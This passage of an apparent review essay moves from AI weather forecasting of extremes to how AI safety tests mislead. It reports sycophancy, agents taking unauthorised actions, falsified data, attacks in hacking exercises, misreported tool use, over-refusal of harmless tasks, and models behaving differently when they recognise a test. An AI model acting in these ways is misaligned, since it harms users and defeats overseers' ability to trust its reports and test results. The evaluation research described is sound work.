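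The choice of reference data also affects the reply's results on heat. Wessel and colleagues mainly report results against the HRES analysis, which developers had used to fine-tune both Google models. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, but not twelve hours later, when it was daytime over most land. An earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, beat the ensemble when scored against ERA5 and lost to it when scored against the HRES analysis.

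Weather station readings provide a more neutral test because neither Google model was trained on them directly, although both reconstructions use them. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 lowered the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen lowered it by 7% and 16%. The AI ensembles still missed about half the station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. These results are the best evidence that the AI ensembles are better at forecasting record heat, though they cover only one year and one variable.

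### Records at one place and extremes anywhere

The replies refute the general claim that AI models forecast record heat worse than physics-based models do. As Wessel and colleagues acknowledge, the replies do not settle whether AI models can extrapolate beyond their training data. A temperature that breaks the record in one town can be ordinary in the training data for another, so a model can predict a local record without extrapolating.

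*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines one such case, the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Around the city, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in GraphCast's training data. GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. Its training data included similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain.

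To test whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, the researchers trained it further on altered data in which similar storms outside the Dubai area never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. The new version still predicted the storm's winds and pressure well, but its rainfall forecast fell to just over 30 mm. The result shows that distant storms influence the forecast for Dubai. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because the altered data trained it to predict no more than 30 mm even for very strong storms.

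Sun and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, in which researchers removed strong events from the training data instead of altering them. An AI model trained without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 could not forecast category 5 cyclones. When the researchers removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast category 5 cyclones in that basin. This is more direct evidence of a limit to extrapolation, but it comes from one older model, FourCastNet, which gives single forecasts. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the AI ensembles in the two replies. According to Physics World, the team behind the global test is now evaluating probabilistic AI models on records.

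AI models can underpredict extreme weather for reasons other than a failure to extrapolate. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020 to 2023 peaked at 30 to 60 mm in 12 hours, while more than 90 mm fell in each, even though the training data contained a similar storm with 126 mm. At least part of such shortfalls comes from smoothing, which averages over possible outcomes. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead, when there was less uncertainty to average over. The later forecast also shows that the network could predict well above the local maximum of 33 mm.

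## Chat assistants tested on single replies and quick approval

A company that runs a chat assistant gets feedback quickly, but it mostly shows whether users liked a reply, and advice about a job or a marriage can take months to turn out well or badly. Many safety tests score only the first reply to a single message, although people hold long conversations with assistants and developers let the same models operate software and robots.

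### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

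OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of a user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

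OpenAI also chose the release from many versions of the update, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Engineers kept the handful of versions with the best intelligence and safety scores, then ran *A/B tests*, which give new versions to a small share of users and compare the results. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH.

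| Check | What it measured | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to reach the A/B tests |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | "Slightly off", to some testers |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and came back daily more often |

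The two accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some experts were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH because users in the A/B test liked it. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

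OpenAI then promised to add such a test, to give hands-on testing more weight, to sometimes run an opt-in trial before a release, and to let behaviour problems block one even when A/B results look good. It also went back to the previous version, from March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

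### Why approval favours flattery

Quick ratings favour a flattering model wrongly if agreement raises the ratings and also does harm that the ratings miss.

The evidence that agreement raises ratings is good, though the effect varies. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These participants tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional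 validation. The published version of that study, as described in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026), found that 11 leading systems already in use affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same preference in three collections of human votes between pairs of replies and found less of it.

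| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena (ordinary users) | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

Some of this preference is healthy, because agreeing with a user who is right is good service. Cases where the user is wrong are more revealing. On mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

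The Chatbot Arena figures are the most relevant to a company running A/B tests, because Arena voters are also ordinary users picking the reply they like. When two replies differed in agreeableness, voters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. At that rate, if two models differed only in agreeableness, the more agreeable one would win a 100-vote test about 96% of the time and a 1,000-vote test practically always, so a larger A/B test makes the mistake of favoring the more agreeable model more certain.

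OpenAI also used user ratings twice, as a reward in training and as a measure in the A/B test. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings can get them by flattering users, and a test that counts those ratings then scores the flattery as an improvement.

The harm is harder to measure. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of the three assistants for three weeks or had no assigned assistant. During that time, self-rated satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 among people with the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 among those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers detected no change in intellectual humility or time spent with others. They had also chosen topics on which uncritical agreement could be harmful.

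Throughout the three weeks, the same people rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the others and felt increasingly understood by it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. As one remedy, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. If that means satisfaction with the assistant, the trial suggests that measuring it over a longer period would not expose the problem.

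Severe harm is too rare to show up in an average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. An A/B test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, who might well give the model a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's own evidence for the direction of the error is weaker than that from these studies. The company had no test for sycophancy, so it couldn't tell whether HH won the A/B test because it flattered users or for some other reason, such as better answers. The missing test doesn't show the direction of the error, because excessive bluntness would have gone unmeasured too. Showing that the A/B test was biased would require sycophancy scores for all the candidates in it, and neither account gives any.

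The timing also suggests that slow harm is not the whole explanation. Users began complaining about HH right away, and OpenAI decided within two days to withdraw it. At least some of the fault was visible early, but averaged ratings from a small group missed it.

Tests on isolated prompts also leave out what an assistant remembers about its user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen cases where memory worsened sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

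### Longer conversations

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations. Each conversation had three user messages that worked towards a breach of the Japan Medical Association's ethics guidelines. Two other language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first reply to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third.

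The conversations tended to start harmlessly and become more harmful as they got longer, so a model's score could fall because the requests got worse and not only because of length. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the user starts with an ordinary academic question and ends with an explicitly harmful request. The user's messages also followed a fixed script, like the recorded frames in open-loop driving tests, so they did not change when the model refused.

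The fall varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9.0 throughout, while three models fine-tuned for medicine scored below 4.0 by the third reply. A test of only the first replies would probably have missed much of this difference.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested each model by having a second copy of it play a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful aims. One aim concerned medical advice that should come from a professional, and the other concerned weapons. A safety classifier labelled every reply.

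| Model | Request | Safe first replies (%) | Safe sixth replies (%) | Safe 51st replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The models' first replies to the weapons request gave no basis for ranking them. On the medical request, Llama did better than GPT-OSS in the first reply but worse by the sixth. However, the design is poorly suited to ranking models, because each model's adversary was a copy of itself, and a more capable model may also be a more effective adversary.

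More explicit requests can't fully explain the decline. As the conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the user's messages as safe, yet the assistant's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, which stay in the text the model reads, may make later ones more likely. They don't attribute the decline to length alone, because the number of turns, the accumulated requests and the earlier concessions all increase together.

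In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, a test of factual knowledge. They asked the same questions first alone and then after 5 to 20 earlier turns, which contained procedural remarks, discussion of related topics, vague invented terms, or hints towards the wrong answer.

As conversations got longer, Phi-4-mini became more accurate in all four kinds of conversation, and DeepSeek-7B in three. Qwen2.5 improved after procedural remarks but got worse after misleading hints. In the conversations with misleading hints, each extra turn reduced its odds of giving a right answer instead of a wrong one by about 1.5%, or about a quarter over 20 turns. It also answered "I don't know" less often as these conversations got longer.

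Qwen2.5 answered 72% of the single questions correctly, against 61% for Phi-4-mini and 14% for DeepSeek-7B. Choosing by these scores would therefore have selected the only model that long misleading conversations made less accurate, although it may still have been the best of the three. These tests measure accuracy, so they don't contradict the results on harmful requests, but they do show that conversation length alone has no fixed effect. Part of the improvement may come from practice with the format, since DeepSeek-7B answered "I don't know" to 42% of the single questions.

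### From talking to acting

A model that is safe in conversation may not be safe when it can act. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models that process text and images on 11 household and laboratory tasks in which an ordinary instruction hides a danger. In one task, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt ran each task in six settings, from a chat about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm, and gave the same information about the danger in each. If the model declined, a scripted operator objected up to three times.

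Across the six models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, and it rose in every task. The whole increase came from the three models with publicly released weights: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never exceeded 10% in any setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%. Anyone who used the chat results to choose between DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Fable 5.2 as a robot controller would have picked DeepSeek, which took unsafe actions far more often in the simulator.

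The models flagged the danger before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes. When they first declined, they gave in to pushback 22% of the time in closed loop, compared with 10% in chat. When Alt added a safe way to do the job, they took it 55% of the time in single-answer settings but only 29% of the time in closed loop.

Counting only unsafe actions would have introduced a different bias, because a robot that refused every job would get a perfect safety score. The two GPT models left 20% and 28% of harmless closed-loop tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other four models.

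With only 11 tasks, the results for individual models are tentative. The scoring method also differed between settings, since a language model judged the single answers while the closed-loop results were based on the simulator's state. Model outputs also expressed suspicion of a test more often in the single-answer settings, which may have made chat look slightly safer.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same gap in six leading models that could make *tool calls*, commands that operate other programs. Every model sometimes refused a harmful request in its text but carried out the forbidden action through a tool. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety. That is about 4% of those runs if the study divided its 17,420 runs evenly among three sets of instructions.

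*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In four of five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of them in four of the five models, so something else must also contribute to the unsafe calls.

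One likely contributor is safety training that consists mostly of conversations. Anthropic reported direct evidence of this in November 2025. Its researchers trained a model on coding tasks in which it learned to *reward hack*, or earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the work. The model then began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, which require a series of actions. The chat tests resembled the safety training, so they measured the model where that training had worked best.

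A later Anthropic study, *training a misaligned reward seeker*, describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to reward hack. It took part in all the simulations of recent unauthorised cyberattacks, while the version without that training never attacked. Yet ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of a problem with the reward-hacking model.

### Predicting the error beforehand

A company that chooses models by user ratings or return visits is likely to err towards flattery, and OpenAI's next major release provided a rough test of this. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5%. The kind of measure that had favoured HH now counted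 against a less flattering model. But whether the error runs towards flattery depends on who gives the ratings, as the Community Alignment votes show.

A conversation includes its first reply, so the chance that every reply is safe can't be higher than the chance that the first one is. Small failure rates also add up over many replies. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. If failures were independent, about 40% of 50-reply conversations would still contain at least one failure at a 99% rate. Failures probably cluster, which would lower that share. None of this shows which of two models will be safer in long conversations, or whether a given reply will be worse because it comes late.

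Moving from chat to action doesn't change safety in the same direction for every model. In the SayDo tests, the average change for the three closed models was −1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range of −13 to 8. Alt suggests that their developers' safety training may cover agent tasks more broadly. A developer who knows that a model's safety training used only conversations has good reason to expect chat tests to overstate its safety in action. A customer comparing other companies' models usually doesn't know what their training covered, so can't tell from chat scores which models will be less safe in action.

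## Safety tests that a model can recognise as tests

A safety test that includes long conversations, tools and every topic users raise could still mislead if the model behaves differently once it recognises the test. Signs that a model has recognised a test are usually called *evaluation awareness*. They can appear in its written reasoning, in its answer when asked whether a conversation is a test, or in its internal activations.

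Let d be how often a model misbehaves in deployment, r the share of test cases it recognises, and s the share of misbehaviour that recognition prevents. If the model is equally likely to recognise every case, its misbehaviour rate on the test is

d(1 − rs).

Suppose recognition prevents all misbehaviour, so that s is 1. Model A misbehaves in 2% of cases in deployment and recognises 10% of test cases as tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1.8%. Model B misbehaves in 3% and recognises 60%, so its measured rate is 1.2%. B therefore appears safer than A, though it is less safe. A larger test would produce this wrong ranking more reliably, and covering more topics wouldn't help if B recognised the new cases just as often.

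If evaluators knew which cases each model had recognised, they could drop those cases and recover d from the rest, unless a model had recognised every case. If all the candidates recognised tests equally often and reacted the same way, there would be a level error but no ranking error. If recognition made a model behave worse, s would be negative and the test would overstate misbehaviour.

### How well models recognise tests

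*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports how well 37 open-weight models judged whether chat transcripts came from a test or from real use. The measure was AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Of the 37 models, 24 did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Fine-tuning a base model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of only about 0.07.

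Much of this skill came from recognising an exam-like format. On a second dataset, which included casually written test questions and real requests written like benchmark questions, the best AUC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's AUC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

A model's activations can still distinguish tests from real use even when a change of format leaves no outward sign that the model recognises the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers using the internal activations of six open-weight models separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUC above 0.7 for each model. Nayan and colleagues found that such a classifier still worked almost perfectly on reworded questions, even though the rewording had cut one model's own accuracy from 58% to 34%.

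### What recognition changes

Models tend to behave more cautiously when their reasoning mentions a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refused more often when they suspected a test of either safety or capabilities, though they complied more when they suspected a capability test than when they suspected a safety test. In the SayDo robot tests, some models also took fewer unsafe actions in episodes where they suspected a test. But these are correlations, and a blatantly harmful request could prompt both a refusal and a suspicion of being tested.

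Adding a cue to an otherwise identical request is a better test of whether the cue changes a model's behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with and without such cues. Without a cue, the models complied with 18.0% of requests on average. This fell to 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the reply, but also to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real, so they may have been reacting to any reminder that the answer mattered. Two other framings left the average at 18.1%. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant change, though 200 requests are too few to detect small changes.

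Some cues made models less cautious. When the team described requests to one 8-billion-parameter model as hypothetical, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous replies, and the share of compliant replies barely changed. But Qwen2-7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by 30 percentage points under a hypothetical framing.

Experiments on internal activations also give conflicting results about the direction of the error. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos, and misaligned behaviour increased, especially cooperation with misuse, as expected if recognising tests had been making the model safer. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful requests succeeded more often when they pushed the activations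 towards "evaluation" and less often when they pushed them towards "deployment", with shifts of 7.5 percentage points. The results may differ because a small open model treats a test as an exercise with no consequences, while a model with more safety training treats it as a check on its conduct, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

The open models that were better at recognising tests from transcripts, as measured by AUC, tended to react less to the framing of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79). The other 14 correlations between measures of awareness and its effects were not significant, so a single awareness score is a poor basis for correcting a safety score.

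Developers still have reason to distrust some results. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests used extreme scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime, and the model's reasoning often identified them as tests. Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation of that kind.

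### Replaying real conversations

Developers can avoid many of the cues by testing a new model on real users' past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about finished work.

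The share of simulated replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often the new model will show that fault. After release, the team runs the same checks on real conversations with the model and compares the two rates. The team also searches the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The data excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but after the model's release and after improving the method.

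Replay removed most of the signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the model was asked to classify conversations and labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, as tests. The model's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

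### Replay compared with difficult prompts

OpenAI's established launch tests include sets of *challenging prompts*, which are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Because the prompts were selected this way, models fail on them far too often for the failure rates to serve as forecasts. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9% of the prompts about hate, but produced hateful content in 0.038% of real replies. The prompts could still be useful if the failure rates on them rose and fell with the real rates.

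Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 of the 27 comparisons, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The gap was smaller over all 27 comparisons, where replay was right in 20 (74%) and the difficult prompts in 16 (59%).

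The difficult prompts made six mistakes in the 13 comparisons, with no strong bias in one direction. They wrongly predicted a rise twice and a fall once. The other three mistakes were ties in the extremism category, where every model failed on 0% of the prompts while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. If the prompts had been reliably wrong, OpenAI could have reversed their predictions. They were right 54% of the time, so reversing them would have gained little, although with only 13 cases the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%.

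The GPT-5 comparisons showed no bias in favour of new models. Excluding ties, the difficult prompts predicted 14 rises in misbehaviour and 10 falls, and in reality there were 12 of each. A bias was expected because a test built from old models' failures should favour new models, which may fail on different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for older models' low scores on a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around the safety training of earlier models.

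The prompts predicted a rise in all eight untied categories for GPT-5.1 and a fall in all eight for GPT-5.2, so their scores may have reflected each model's general strictness more than its behaviour in any one category. Replay had a similar problem with GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall in all nine categories, but three rose, one of them only slightly.

### Where the forecasts failed

For GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of its better and worse forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

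| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

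Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates changed most. It beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it moved less. However, the categories are grouped by their outcomes, much as in weather tests that score only record-breaking days. The assumption of no change is therefore wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which group each category will fall into.

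The forecasts for disallowed content were also too low in 8 of 11 categories. Across all the forecasts, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones but often not to detect a modest change between models.

The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have been about three times too low. The same behaviour had earlier provided the best evidence that the search for unlisted faults works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective search of simulated replies found it, so OpenAI could have used the method to discover it before that release. However, finding one fairly common fault is little evidence of how well the search would find others.

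To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference from the real rates then had to come from the simulated environment, which included imperfect imitations of the model's tools. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was generating replies with a different set-up from the one serving real users, which they have since fixed.

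Tools are harder to imitate when a model works as an agent, because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and online services. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so the team had a second model produce the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original tool results, a copy of the code from that time, and records of similar commands, and it had read-only access to network services.

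They tested the imitation on coding work by OpenAI's staff. A judge model saw one real and one simulated version of the same task. Without the extra information, the judge took the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

### What replay leaves out

A random sample of conversations contains few rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says replay could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages in its experiments. Testing for severe, rare harms therefore still requires difficult prompts, even though they were poor at predicting changes in common faults.

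Replay also can't include requests that nobody made to the old model. If a new model can use a new tool or finish a much longer task, people will use it in ways that the old conversations don't contain. Recent conversations can't cover a feature that hasn't launched, but they should help with gradual changes in use. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next.

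Replay also omits users' reactions to the new model. Each conversation contains the old model's replies up to the last user message, and the new model adds only one reply, so replay has the same limitation as open-loop scoring of driving models. If a new model would encourage a user's delusion over several turns, the test includes only its first reply.

This omission probably had little effect on the measured rates for the GPT-5 releases. GPT-5.4's own conversations included users' reactions to it, and using them instead of GPT-5.2's conversations changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But these models were closely related, and the checks covered only the final reply in each conversation, so both the forecast and the follow-up could have missed harm to a user that developed slowly.

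### Safety reports in late 2026

OpenAI used replay to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, and Sol received 73. But replay had not eliminated evaluation awareness in agents. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had produced.

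Even if awareness had prevented every serious action in those tasks, the adjusted counts would be about 38 flags for Astra and 75 for Sol, assuming the tasks were otherwise typical. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra's lead grew slightly, from 53% fewer serious flags than Sol to about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore explains little of the difference between the two models. Unstated awareness could still matter, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's.

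The same system card describes tests of Astra by two outside groups, which drew more cautious conclusions. In a simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed. Because of this high level of awareness and because testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

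The UK AI Security Institute faced the opposite risk, that its test made Astra look more dangerous than it was. It gave the model simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly identified a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality, but the institute could not yet tell whether this was so. It notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

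Newer models also show more signs of recognising tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated its awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The formula at the start of this section supports him if recognising a test makes these models behave more safely, since an equal score with a higher r then implies a higher d. But if recognition makes them more careless, as may have happened in the hacking exercises, the same scores would imply an improvement.

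Other developers still rely on prompts written or collected for testing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) begins its safety results by reporting that the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Neither figure estimates how often Beam will cause harm in use. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, and people can run such models on their own computers, so the company may have few conversations of its own to replay.

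### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats from 2023 and 2024, shared with the users' consent. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

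*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and ranked them separately in each category. These rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from real use. An outside evaluator could use such a test to notice a large difference between models, but not to rank models with similar results.

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which makes many kinds of deception harder to identify. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grading model, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

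They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, the replay and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The two tests are very different and they agree, but both could be wrong in the same way, and nobody compared either ranking with real use of the other companies' models. The grader was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured models trained under similar policies.

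WildChat is least useful for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have two user messages or fewer, and the conversations predate most current tool use. In the six categories most closely tied to tool use, including false claims about tools and about finished tasks, the forecasting errors were about 37 times as large as in the others.

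## How the cases compare, and how to predict the direction of the error

In some of the eight cases, someone could predict the direction of the error before seeing deployment results. In others, researchers found the error first and explained it later, which is weaker evidence that anyone could predict the next error.

| Case | Uncovered range | What validation rewarded | Mechanism | Predicted or explained afterwards | Repair |
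|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein models | Variants fitter or more distant than the measured ones | Accuracy on ordinary variants | The best settings depend on whether the learned pattern continues | Explained afterwards, with opposite directions on two proteins | Validate on the fittest measured variants (untried) |
| Short training runs | The rest of the run | Low loss soon | Low learning rates cut noise early but make slow progress in shallow directions | Predicted from a simple model, though some later studies found the reverse | Compare finished runs, or extrapolate the trend |
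| Base language models | Behaviour after fine-tuning | Close fit to ordinary text | A closer fit can make later training less effective or more damaging | Mostly explained afterwards | Fine-tune the leading candidates before choosing |
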